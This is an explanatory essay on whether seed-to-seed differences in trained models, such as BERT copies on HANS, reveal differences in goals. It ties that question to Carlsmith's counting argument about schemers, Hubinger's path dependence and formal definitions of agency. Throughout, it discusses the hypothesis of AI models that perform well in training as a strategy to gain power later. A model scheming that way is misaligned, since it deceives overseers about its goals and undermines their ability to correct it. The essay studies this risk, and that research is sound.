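# Do differences between training seeds show differences in goals?

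## What is a seed study, and what does it have to do with goals?

A seed study is a machine learning experiment that repeats a training procedure, changing only the random seed, and compares the resulting models. The seed is a number that determines the random parts of a training run, such as the model's initial weights and the order of the data. In some seed studies, the models score almost the same on inputs that resemble their training data but differ, sometimes widely, on unfamiliar inputs.

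For an engineer, this is mostly a reliability problem. Some AI safety researchers also see it as possible evidence about goals. If one procedure can produce models that look the same in training and act differently afterwards, then perhaps training does not determine a model's goals, and a model could end up with a goal that nobody intended and that its scores did not reveal. This connects seed studies to a dispute about scheming, the possibility that an AI system performs well in training as a strategy for gaining power later.

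### What the seed controls

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights. Each step runs a new small batch of examples through the network, computes the loss (a number that grows as the outputs get worse), and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, and a long run can take hundreds of thousands of steps. In reinforcement learning, the network instead acts in an environment, and the updates make actions that earned reward more likely. Language models usually go through pretraining, where they learn to predict text from an enormous collection, and then fine-tuning, which is much shorter and trains them on a particular task.

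The starting weights and the order of the examples both come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose whole output is determined by one initial number, called the seed. Two runs with the same seed start with the same weights and go through the same examples in the same order, and changing the seed changes both the weights and the order.

Studies differ in how much the seed controls. In the 45 new pretraining runs of *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the seed set the initial weights and the data order for the whole of pretraining. There were nine runs for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned a single pretrained language model, BERT, 100 times, varying only the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the fine-tuning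 examples. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) separates the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds by using fourteen fine-tuning seeds for each of seven pretraining seeds. It concludes that pretraining determines how well a model generalizes after fine-tuning, although performance in pretraining does not predict which models will do well.

### Testing on familiar and unfamiliar ground

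Suppose a network learns to read handwritten postcodes from one city's mail. Testing it on new envelopes from the same city is an in-distribution test, because they come from the same distribution as the training data. Testing it on envelopes from another country, where people write their ones and sevens differently, is an out-of-distribution (OOD) test. McCoy and colleagues point out that standard test sets in language processing are in-distribution, so a model can pass them with shallow rules of thumb that would fail elsewhere. Any distribution other than the training one counts as OOD, so a model has no single OOD score, and seeds that give similar results under one change of conditions may give different results under another.

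Models show behavioural divergence when they perform alike in-distribution but disagree out of distribution (OOD). The standard example is the 100 copies of BERT, which scored within 1.2 percentage points of each other on the in-distribution test but far apart on part of an OOD test.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* compares models from 266 seeds, matched unusually closely on pretraining loss. For each seed, the experimenters took the copy of the model saved when its loss on held-out data first fell to 0.960, give or take 0.005, and fine-tuned every copy for the same length of time. Generalization scores after fine-tuning ranged from 0.078 to 0.453, with a median of 0.151. The models took different amounts of pretraining to reach the matched loss (some took 230,000 steps and others 656,000), and those that reached it sooner generalized slightly better.

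Scores are a blunt way to compare models, since two of them can get 84% right and fail on different examples. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compare the predictions themselves. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. If one seed gives token *w* the probability *p*(*w*) and another gives it *q*(*w*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

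KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*w*) log [*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*)],

where the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they part. Averaging this quantity, they found that models from different seeds start out nearly uniform, converge sharply, diverge sharply, and then slowly come back together. Larger models came back together faster late in training; the smaller ones never did. So "do the seeds agree?" can have different answers for different sizes of model and different moments in the same run.

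### Why data can leave the solution open

Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points on a graph, so the points alone do not determine where the curve goes between or beyond them. Similarly, training data alone do not determine which function a network learns.

Researchers had long known this when D'Amour and colleagues (2020) named the practical version of it in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance in the training domain. Held-out performance is measured on new examples, so these predictors have done more than memorise their training data. D'Amour and colleagues identified underspecification as a key reason why models behave badly in the real world, and observed that practitioners often treat such predictors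 as interchangeable based on their scores.

Something must still determine which solution a run reaches. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk on scheming, Hubinger (2022) borrows an example from Ajeya Cotra, who writes on risks from AI. A network is trained to tell blue figures of one shape from red figures of another. Then the experimenter swaps the colours, so that sorting by colour and sorting by shape, which worked equally well in training, give opposite answers. According to Hubinger, networks always sort by colour. Anything other than the observed data that makes a learning process favour one solution over another is usually called inductive bias.

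In the colour example, the data are thoroughly ambiguous, but on Hubinger's account every run resolves the ambiguity the same way. A seed study of that task would therefore find no divergence, because seed studies detect only the ambiguity that chance resolves.

The same ambiguity can arise between goals. A goal is roughly an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about across varied circumstances, though there are rival definitions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent that learns to label code from labels that are always correct. The agent might learn to predict the correct label or the label that the human engineer would give. Both goals are optimal in training, but they can lead to different labels on adversarial code, where the engineer can be wrong. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation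 but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

### Schemers and the counting argument

People worry most about an unintended goal that would lead a model to hide it. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether advanced AIs might perform well in training in order to gain power later for themselves or other AIs, and he calls such models schemers. A schemer has to understand that it is in training and what the training rewards. It also has to care about something beyond the episode, Carlsmith's term for the period over which training actively pressures the model to optimize. Finally, it has to judge that scoring well now will serve that concern, for instance because a high-scoring model is less likely to have its goals changed.

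Carlsmith compares schemers with other models that would also earn high reward. His running example is a model that gets reward for collecting gold coins during an episode. A "training saint" values gold coins on the episode. A "reward-on-the-episode seeker" values the reward itself. A third kind of model values something else that correlated very closely with gold coins in training, such as "gold round things" if every gold round thing in training was a coin, and pursues it without thinking about the training process.

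1. Each kind of non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any goal that reaches beyond the episode: paperclips, staples or happiness over all time would each do, provided that scheming really is a good strategy for getting them.
3. So, in this sense, there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that perform well in training.
4. Other things equal, then, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

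Carlsmith puts "more" in scare quotes. The space of possible goals has no obvious units, and Carlsmith grants that the argument strictly needs a measure over that space, for which "count" is a loose stand-in.

Carlsmith separates two versions of the argument. The "strict" version infers the probability of getting a schemer directly from the number of possible schemers. On its most natural reading, it treats SGD as a random draw from all the models that perform well. If *S* of those models are schemers and *N* are not, the chance of getting a schemer is *S*/(*S* + *N*), which is close to 1 if *S* is vastly larger than *N*. Carlsmith is not sure that this is a good approximation, because SGD might favour one whole class of models over another. He compares it to guessing where Bob went for dinner. If Bob prefers Mexican food, you can't infer much from the fact that the area has ten Chinese restaurants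 for every Mexican one.

The "hazy" version has a weaker conclusion. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless somebody has a good account of why training would not select a schemer. The number of goals that lead to scheming still matters here. Carlsmith notes that a model could in principle play along with training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, but he would not give that possibility significant weight merely because nobody had ruled it out. Scheming is different because so many goals lead to it. He calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal" but says it is the one that moves him. His overall estimate, which he describes as a number from his gut, is about 25% that a goal-directed, situationally aware and somewhat better than human model, trained by baseline methods,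 would be performing well in substantial part as a strategy for gaining power.

Belrose and Pope (2024) reject both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They argue that each relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when nothing seems to favour one. The same reasoning, they say, would wrongly predict that neural networks memorise their training data and fail on everything else.

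### Path dependence

A perfect schemer and a perfect saint behave identically in training. Hubinger concludes that only the inductive biases of the training process can determine which one results, and he considers two pictures of how those biases work. In the first, different runs can produce very different models, depending on what each model happened to learn early on. He offers the BERT fine-tuning runs as evidence for this. In the second, similar runs all arrive at essentially the same solution, whatever happened along the way. Here he cites grokking, where a network does poorly on an arithmetic task for a very long time and then settles on the exact algorithm. At the time of the talk, he leaned slightly towards the second picture. Seed studies are relevant to the debate about scheming because they provide evidence about how much chance differences between runs affect the final model.

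Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process and its dynamics. They break it into separate questions about properties that they suspect go together. One question is how much the final models differ across training runs with different seeds. For present-day models, they mean differences in generalization and internal representations. For more capable models, they would want to know whether properties like "deceptiveness" and "goal" vary across runs.

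They also ask whether runs fall into a few discrete clusters or spread along a continuum. In their hypothetical example, a model answers five related reasoning questions with five yeses or five noes and never a mixture, which would be a sign of clusters. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that networks that learned addition independently fell into two groups at many model sizes, one with high ability to handle lengths outside the training range and one with low ability. Researchers can count the runs in each cluster, but on a continuum they first have to decide where one outcome stops and the next begins.

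Hebbar and Hubinger stay mostly agnostic about how path-dependent training is. They separate two things that "path dependence" can suggest: how well a model halfway through training predicts the finished one, and how well one finished run predicts another. Comparing the final models in a seed study bears on the second. Carlsmith prefers not to rely on the idea of path dependence at all, because he thinks it lumps together properties that are better treated separately.

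### From seeds to schemers

Together, Hubinger's use of the BERT runs and Carlsmith's counting argument suggest an inference from differences between seeds to schemers, though neither author spells it out in this form. In this inference, the seeds are evidence that training leaves a model's goals open. Someone who already accepts the counting argument on other grounds doesn't need that evidence.

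As an everyday example, Ana and Ben work at the returns desk of a shop. The rule is to refund anything returned within thirty days, and a supervisor checks every refund. For a year the two clerks make the same decisions. Then the shop drops the rule, tells them to use their judgement, and stops having the supervisor check refunds. Ana now refunds almost everyone and Ben almost no one, and their manager begins to wonder what each of them had wanted all along.

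1. Models that differ only in their seed match in training. Ana and Ben have the same record for the year.
2. The same models differ OOD. Once the rule and the supervisor are gone, the clerks part ways.
3. The difference is a systematic rule and not a capability failure, meaning an error that a model makes because it cannot do what the situation requires, whatever it aims at. Ben might have misread the new instructions. This step says that he understood them, and that his refusals follow a pattern from which one could predict the next.
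4. The rule expresses a goal. A pattern could also come from a heuristic, a rule from features of the input to an output that worked in training and does not adjust its means to reach an outcome. Perhaps Ben says no out of habit whenever a receipt looks old. To credit him with the goal of keeping money in the till is to say that he would look for another way of keeping it there if saying no stopped working.
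5. Variation in goals among models that trained equally well shows that training does not select among those goals. The shop's rule and its supervisor were as content with Ben's motive as with Ana's.
6. Schemer-like goals, being numerous, therefore deserve substantial probability. A third clerk might have kept a spotless record for the year because he wanted the keys to the safe, and there is no end to the things he might want the money for.

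## Do seeds that disagree follow different rules, or are some just less able?

Steps 1 to 3 of the inference are about behaviour alone: the models match in training, they differ out of distribution, and the difference is a systematic rule rather than a capability failure. The 100 copies of BERT are the standard example for all three steps. BERT dates from 2018 and is tiny by today's standards, so these results tell us little directly about current systems. They are still useful because two later studies used the same 100 models. One compared them with retrained copies, and the other sorted them into groups.

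### The BERT experiment

McCoy and colleagues trained copies of BERT on natural language inference. In this task, the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him". The training examples came from MNLI, a large crowdsourced collection of such pairs. Each copy went through the examples three times, and training adjusted both BERT's own weights and those of the small classifier on top.

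On 9,815 new MNLI pairs, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 copies got the same 6,526 pairs right and the same 526 wrong. Some of those 526 arguably have the wrong label in the dataset, and others require counting or a fact about the world, such as how long a forearm is. So step 1 looks good here, and the agreement on individual pairs is better evidence for it than the similar overall scores.

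The OOD test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that use any of three shortcuts. A model using the lexical overlap heuristic predicts that a premise entails any hypothesis made entirely of words from the premise. With the subsequence heuristic, it predicts that the premise entails any unbroken run of its words, and with the constituent heuristic, any complete grammatical unit inside it. For each heuristic, HANS has examples where the shortcut gives the right answer and examples where it gives the wrong one. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for shared words will label this pair as entailment.

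Nearly all the copies did almost perfectly on examples where the shortcuts give the right answer, but most did badly where the shortcuts mislead. Their scores varied widely on the misleading overlap examples, where accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. On the simplest kind, where the subject and object swap places as in the doctor and lawyer example, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%.

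The variation is less even across constructions than this range suggests. HANS has fifteen constructions on which a shortcut misleads. On five of them, the best copy beat the worst by more than 50 percentage points. On another five, the seed made little difference, because no copy got more than 5% right. One of these is the passive. Given "The senators were helped by the managers", practically every copy accepted "The senators helped the managers".

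McCoy and colleagues think the variation probably comes from the shape of the loss surface (the loss as a function of all the weights). If the surface has many low points that fit the training data equally well, the initial weights and the order of the examples determine which one a run reaches. They expected even more variation if BERT's pretraining seed also varied. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* is consistent with that expectation because it traces differences in generalization to the pretraining seed.

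### Reading the scores

HANS merges "contradiction" and "neutral" into a single label, "non-entailment", so there are two possible answers and a model that guesses will score about 50%. If it guessed on 100 misleading pairs, it would get all of them wrong about once in 10³⁰ attempts. A copy that scores 0% on subject-object swaps is therefore following a rule, and the overlap heuristic is the obvious candidate.

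Scores in the middle are much harder to interpret. The copy at 66% got a third of the swaps wrong, so it hasn't mastered them either. It might apply the overlap heuristic to some verbs and the correct rule to others, respond to particular words rather than to who did what to whom, or be barely sensitive to word order and lean slightly towards answering "non-entailment". Accuracy on swaps alone can't separate these possibilities. A model that always answered "non-entailment" would score 100% on the misleading pairs even if it ignored the sentences entirely, so one also has to check the pairs where entailment is the right answer.

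So the BERT results show a clear rule at the bottom of the range, but they don't show what the instances at the top are doing. An earlier experiment that McCoy and colleagues describe makes a clearer case for different rules, because the instances at both ends of the range were consistent. In 2018, McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained 100 instances of each of six types of network on artificial data that fitted two generalizations equally well. Some types of network learned the same generalization in every run. In other types, some instances strongly favored one generalization and the rest strongly favored the other.

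A perfectly consistent rule can still come from a capability failure, although step 3 is worded as if it couldn't. Suppose Ben refuses every return that comes with a handwritten receipt. His manager can predict his next decision, so Ben has a rule, but he might have it because he can't read handwriting. Similarly, a model that had no information about word order could fall back on shared words every time and score exactly 0%.

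A model can arrive at the same rule because an ability is missing or because it is unused. The ability is missing if nothing in the model could support the right answer, and unused if the model has what it needs but training did not connect it to the task. Differences between seeds can be evidence of different goals only if the seeds share an ability and use it differently. If one seed can't tell subjects from objects, its errors are no more evidence of an unusual goal than a short-sighted person's misreadings are.

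### Was the ability missing or unused?

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) tested this for BERT as a whole by comparing two hypotheses. According to the representational inadequacy hypothesis, pretraining never gave BERT some of the grammatical information that HANS requires. According to the missed connection hypothesis, BERT extracts that information from a sentence but does not use it, because few MNLI examples show that grammar matters to the answer.

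The hypotheses make different predictions about retraining. If BERT only missed the connection, a few examples of one construction should be enough to teach it that word order matters, and the improvement should carry over to other constructions. If the information is missing, BERT will need many more examples and will have to learn each construction mostly from scratch.

Min and colleagues took sentences from MNLI and swapped the subject and object. For example, they paired the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labeled the pair "non-entailment". They did this automatically and accepted that some labels would be wrong, since if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably did meet the buyer. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to the 297,000 ordinary training examples and fine-tuned BERT fifteen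 times with each amount.

Mean accuracy on the misleading overlap examples rose from 0.28 without the extra pairs to 0.46, 0.71 and 0.73. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 0.84 throughout. Adding pairs of randomly shuffled sentences with random labels didn't help, so the improvement did not come from merely disturbing the link between shared words and entailment. And although the extra pairs contained only one construction, accuracy went up on others:

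| Construction | A false inference of this kind | Range over the 100 original copies | Their mean | Mean with 1,215 extra pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | 0–66% | 19% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 4–76% | 41% | 89% |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw → The banker called the tourists | 9–67% | 33% | 83% |
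| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists → The presidents saw the tourists | 12–72% | 45% | 81% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0–4% | 1% | 13% |

Performance improved most on the four constructions where the original seeds varied most. I think this is good evidence that BERT had much of the relevant ability before fine-tuning, because 400 sentences, about 0.1% of the training set, are not many to learn English syntax from.

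Retraining also lowered accuracy from 0.96 to 0.77 on overlap examples where entailment is the right answer, so the retrained models had become more likely to predict "non-entailment" in general. That shift can't explain the whole gain on examples where non-entailment is right. A model that predicted "non-entailment" more often regardless of grammar would lose as much accuracy on the entailment examples as it gained on the others, but these models lost 19 points and gained 45.

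Passives are the exception. Min and colleagues suggest that here the representational inadequacy hypothesis may be right, and that BERT would need many more examples to learn what passives imply. Their more detailed results could also mean that the models learned a new shortcut. Accuracy on true inferences from passives fell from 100% to 67%, while the models still accepted 87% of the false ones, so they now accepted false inferences more often than true ones. All the extra pairs taught that if two nouns trade places, the answer is "non-entailment", and the nouns do trade places in a true inference from a passive to an active sentence. But this shortcut can't explain the improvement on conjunctions, because the nouns stay in the same order in the example above. The extra pairs probably taught the models both some syntax and this shortcut.

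All 100 original copies of BERT started from the same pretrained weights, so they all started with any ability that pretraining provided. This counts against the idea that the low scorers never had the ability. But fine-tuning changed those weights, and an unlucky run might have damaged it instead of leaving it unused.

Min and colleagues did not test this seed by seed. They mixed the extra pairs into training from the start and fine-tuned new copies, so their experiment doesn't show what the old copy at 0% could have done. A direct test would be to train each of the 100 finished copies briefly on the same few swapped sentences and record how quickly it improved on constructions those sentences did not include. If the lowest-scoring copies improved as fast as the highest-scoring ones, the seeds would differ in how they used a shared ability, but if these copies needed many times more examples,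 some seeds would just be less able.

### Do the copies fall into groups?

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for groups among the 100 copies using the loss surface. Take the weights of two finished copies, *θ*_A and *θ*_B, and mix them:

*θ*_α = *α* *θ*_A + (1 − *α*) *θ*_B, with *α* between 0 and 1.

Each value of *α* gives a model on the straight line between the two copies. The copies lie in the same basin if the loss stays low all along the line, and a ridge separates them if it rises in the middle. The height of the ridge is the largest amount by which a mixture's loss exceeds the corresponding weighted average of the two copies' losses. Juneja and colleagues used a slightly stricter measure, the highest ridge on any stretch of the line. They calculated it for every pair of copies and grouped the copies by the results.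 They measured the loss on MNLI, so the grouping did not use HANS.

The seeds fell into a large cluster and a small cluster of 12. On the misleading overlap examples, the large cluster averaged 30.1% accuracy and the small one 9.6%. Both figures are well below chance, so the clusters don't separate seeds that understand grammar from seeds that don't.

The order reverses on the constituent heuristic. Copies that resist it tend to belong to the small cluster, which relies most on overlap. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the large cluster tends to acquire shortcuts that require some awareness of sentence structure, while the small one treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words. If the small cluster were simply worse at the task, it would probably do worse on both the overlap and the constituent examples. This is the best evidence for step 3 from the BERT copies.

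However, a difference in capability could also explain this result, as Juneja and colleagues point out. Copies that resist the constituent heuristic tend to do worse on MNLI and on most of the other tests, and the researchers conjecture that these copies have failed to acquire syntax. A model has to recognise clauses to be misled by this heuristic, so a bag-of-words model is immune to it.

The clusters also complicate step 1. Mean accuracy on MNLI was 84.4% in the large cluster and 83.9% in the small one. That half-point gap is 2.5 times the standard deviation within the large cluster, and the full range over all 100 copies is only 1.2 points. Part of the OOD difference might therefore reflect a small difference in overall quality. Juneja and colleagues argue that the clusters separate more cleanly on HANS than on MNLI, and that a general quality difference would not explain why the difference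 reverses on the constituent examples.

The clusters are also not sharply separated. Members of the large cluster near its edge behave a little more like the small cluster than the rest do. Hebbar and Hubinger ask whether runs form discrete groups or a continuum. The BERT copies fall somewhere in between, because they form two basins but their behaviour varies gradually within each basin and towards the boundary.

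Juneja and colleagues checked whether models in the small cluster just needed more training. They used another task, judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, where fine-tuned copies of BERT also formed two clusters. As training went on, some of the weaker models near the boundary drifted towards the better cluster, but those in the middle of the weaker cluster settled more firmly into it, so more fine-tuning would not have moved them to the better one.

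Longer pretraining might have removed the clusters among BERT seeds. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, with a slightly different objective. When Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned it on MNLI, it did significantly better than BERT on the misleading overlap examples and showed no clear clusters. They suggest that BERT's clusters may be a sign that a model could still benefit from longer pretraining. If so, this disagreement between seeds occurs when models are only partly competent, and it may not appear in more capable ones.

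### Noise and failed runs

Seeds can also appear to disagree because any test set is finite, so some models do better on it by luck. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, measured how much of the variation between seeds is due to this kind of luck. He trained 60,000 image classifiers with the same settings on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and split the test images into two halves. The quarter of the runs that did best on one half were, on average, only 0.02 percentage points better than the mean on the other half, so their better scores on the first half were mostly luck.

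To separate luck from real differences, Jordan subtracts the variation that luck would produce by itself. Let *n* be the number of test examples and *ε*ᵢ the fraction of runs that get example *i* wrong. His estimate of the real variance between models is

*σ*² = [*n* / (*n* − 1)] × [Var(test error across runs) − (1/*n*²) Σ *ε*ᵢ(1 − *ε*ᵢ)].

The sum is the variance that test accuracy would have if a model's errors on different examples were independent. For the CIFAR-10 classifiers, the standard deviation of test accuracy was about 0.15 points, but only about 0.03 points after subtracting this sum from the total variance.

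Seeds differ more when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The real standard deviation in accuracy between seeds was 0.034 points on the ordinary validation images, but 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object and about 0.18 on each of two other shifted sets. So noise explains most of the differences between seeds on ordinary test data, but not the differences on shifted data. Jordan says the reason for this is unknown.

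The BERT copies' scores on subject-object swaps vary too much for independent errors to explain, so step 2 holds for them. The scores have a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. Independent errors could produce that much variation only on a test of about five sentences, and HANS is far larger.

Jordan's method provides less evidence about step 3. The variance that remains after the subtraction comes from errors that occur together, meaning that a model that gets one swap wrong is likely to get the next one wrong too. Either a rule or a missing ability would cause this.

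In his ImageNet results, the seeds mostly didn't differ in a general ability to handle unfamiliar images. If they had, a seed that did well on one unfamiliar kind of image would tend to do well on the rest. But accuracy on sketches was essentially unrelated to accuracy on ObjectNet, another of the shifted sets (*R*² = 0.001, where 1 would mean that one score determined the other). The only notable relationship was between two sets that both contain many sketch-like images, and even there *R*² was 0.14. The seeds could still differ in narrower abilities, such as recognising things from their outlines.

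The other mundane explanation is that a training run went wrong. In PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues checked whether any of their 45 new runs and five older ones had a final accuracy more than two standard deviations from the mean for its model size. Only seeds 3 and 4 of the largest size did, and they were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss during training.

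*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) left out the same two seeds because of the spikes, then measured how much the remaining seeds of that size differed in the probabilities they gave to 10,000 texts. These seeds differed by around 0.1 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.15 to 1.7 between models of different sizes. Healthy runs with different seeds were therefore fairly similar, at least on text of the kind they had trained on.

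A run that breaks down in training fails step 1, and a seed study that kept such runs would count the effects of failed training as divergence. None of the BERT copies appears to have broken down, since even the worst scored 83.6% on MNLI.

### Newer language models

PolyPythias models trained from different seeds can also have similar scores but disagree on particular questions. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each seed's multiple-choice answers with those of seed 0 using Cohen's *κ*, which is 0 when two sets of answers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they are identical. By the end of training, *κ* was about 0.5. If there were four options and the models chose each equally often, they would give the same answer to about 62% of the questions. These small models can't answer many of the questions, so much of the disagreement may come from different guesses.

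Other recent results also show more disagreement where the models have learned less. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) studies how language models learn action nominal constructions (phrases like "the enemy's destruction of the city"). It compares three seeds by checking whether each gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. The median gap between the best and worst seed was just 0.02 on a learning scale from 0 to 1. The few grammatical phenomena with larger gaps tended to have lower accuracy. One had a gap of 0.177 and a mean accuracy of 75.2%, where chance is 50%.

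Fehlauer and colleagues found a similar pattern in the seeds' probabilities, which converged faster and more reliably for frequent tokens and function words, such as "the" and "of", than for rare tokens and content words.

I don't think these results establish that seeds disagree because some lack ability. Models that all score near 100% can rarely disagree, so disagreement will tend to go with lower accuracy whatever causes the errors. A model that has an ability but doesn't use it would also score badly. Finding out what the weaker seeds could already do would require retraining them on a few examples, which none of these three studies does.

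*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a test that could help show which rule a seed has learned. The experimenters varied how strongly particular tokens were associated with particular roles in the training data, then reversed those pairings in the test. A model that has learned which token usually fills which role should give wrong answers, while one that has learned the underlying rule should be unaffected. The models failed when the vocabulary had 100 tokens and the association was perfect, but with larger vocabularies they passed however strong the association was.

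This experiment varied the data, not the seed. Someone could repeat it with many seeds, at a vocabulary size between those that reliably fail and those that reliably pass, to see whether changing only the seed can make a model learn the rule instead of the association. The results would also be less ambiguous than HANS scores, because the association and the rule each predict a definite answer. The experimenters would still need something like Min and colleagues' retraining to learn whether the models that failed lacked an ability or had it and didn't use it.

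### What a classifier can show

Suppose the direct test on the 100 BERT copies showed that the copies at 0% catch up after a handful of examples, so they had the ability all along, and that the two clusters rely on different shortcuts. This would be the most favourable result for the inference, and steps 1 to 3 would hold for these models. Different seeds would have produced different rules from the same data and abilities.

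The copies would still not be trying to bring about any outcome. A BERT classifier receives two sentences and returns a label. The label doesn't affect which sentences come next, and the classifier can't do anything else if the label fails to achieve something. Ben's manager could take away his power to refuse refunds and see what he did next, but no comparable test is possible with a copy of BERT. We can already predict what the copy at 0% will do with the next swapped sentence from the rule that it labels a pair as entailment whenever the words overlap. Adding that it wants overlapping sentences to count as entailments would predict nothing more.

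## When is a difference between two models a difference in goals?

A copy of BERT can't pursue anything, so from step 4 onwards the inference requires systems that act. Suppose two delivery robots, A and B, were trained identically except for the seed. Training rewarded them for leaving parcels at the drop-off bay, which was next to the charging point in every training warehouse. Both robots deliver almost every parcel. Then somebody moves the bay to the far end of the building. A takes its parcels to the bay, while B leaves them at the charging point.

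Step 4 is the claim that B's rule expresses a goal. The rest of the inference also requires A to have a goal, and a different one from B's. But both robots could be trying to reach the bay, with B wrong about where it is. The robots would then have the same goal, so the seeds wouldn't differ in goals.

Researchers also mean different things by "goal", and B has one on some definitions but not on others.

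### Goals as explanations of behaviour

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has goals to the extent that we can predict it well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and asking what such an agent would do. He calls this approach the intentional stance. He contrasts it with the physical stance, in which we predict a system from its physical makeup and the laws of physics.

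*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) goes through three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly give the path of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. A program that plays go well is much easier to describe as wanting to win. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) asks only whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with those of a rational agent that has beliefs and a goal, not whether that description is better than a mechanical one.

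Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a calculation. They describe a device by its mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimises. An observer watches a trajectory *τ*, the record of what the system saw and did, and asks which kind of description makes it more probable. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the two sides as

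*p*_agt(*τ*) = Σ *p*_agt(*τ* | *R*) *η*_agt(*R*), summing over reward functions *R*,

*p*_dev(*τ*) = Σ *p*_dev(*τ* | *d*) *η*_dev(*d*), summing over devices *d*.

Here *p*_agt(*τ* | *R*) is the probability that an agent pursuing *R* would produce the trajectory, and *η*_agt(*R*) is the prior, the weight the observer gives to *R* before watching. The device side works the same way. Each sum is a mixture, a weighted average over all the hypotheses of one kind. If the observer starts with even odds between agents and devices, as Orseau and colleagues do, then

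P(agent | *τ*) = *p*_agt(*τ*) / [*p*_agt(*τ*) + *p*_dev(*τ*)].

Langosco and colleagues use this to define goal misgeneralization, which occurs when a trained system earns low reward out of distribution and the agent mixture, on average, gives its trajectories a higher probability than the device mixture does. We can use the same quantities to infer which goal the system seems to have, since the probability of *R* after observing a trajectory *τ* is proportional to *p*_agt(*τ* | *R*) *η*_agt(*R*). In a seed study, researchers could calculate these probabilities for each seed and check whether they favor different goals.

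### The gridworld check

Langosco and colleagues tried out their definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares with a start and a goal. They did not use trained networks for this. They wrote rules that generate four types of path:

- In-distribution: the shortest path from a random start to the goal in its usual place.
- Goal misgeneralization: the goal moves to a random square, but the path still leads to the usual place.
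- Capability failure: random moves for 50 steps, except that a path which happens to cross the usual route from start to goal follows it to the end. This imitates a system that has memorised one route.
- Robust: the shortest path to the goal, wherever it is.

| Type of path | −log *p*_agt(*τ*) | −log *p*_dev(*τ*) | P(agent \| *τ*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
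| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a more probable path, and because the logarithms are natural, a gap of 15 is a factor of more than three million in probability. As intended, the definition attributes the path that leads efficiently to the wrong square to an agent, but not the wandering path. Neither mixture fits the wandering path well, though the device mixture fits it slightly better.

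This test was easy, though, because the devices could respond only to the kind of square in front of them, whereas the agents had access to their position on the grid. A device with a table listing one move for each of the 400 squares could produce the goal misgeneralization path from any start, but the device mixture contained no such tables. There are 4⁴⁰⁰ of them, so an observer who spread the prior evenly would give each one almost no probability and might well still prefer the agent, but that preference would depend heavily on the prior.

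The result also depends on which agent hypotheses are included. In one trajectory that Orseau and colleagues constructed, the system heads for one balloon, turns round before reaching it and goes to another. The negative log probability was 64.5 for the device mixture and 92.1 for agents that keep one goal throughout, so the device mixture fit better. When they allowed agents to switch goals, the agents' figure fell to 30.3, a much better fit than the device mixture's.

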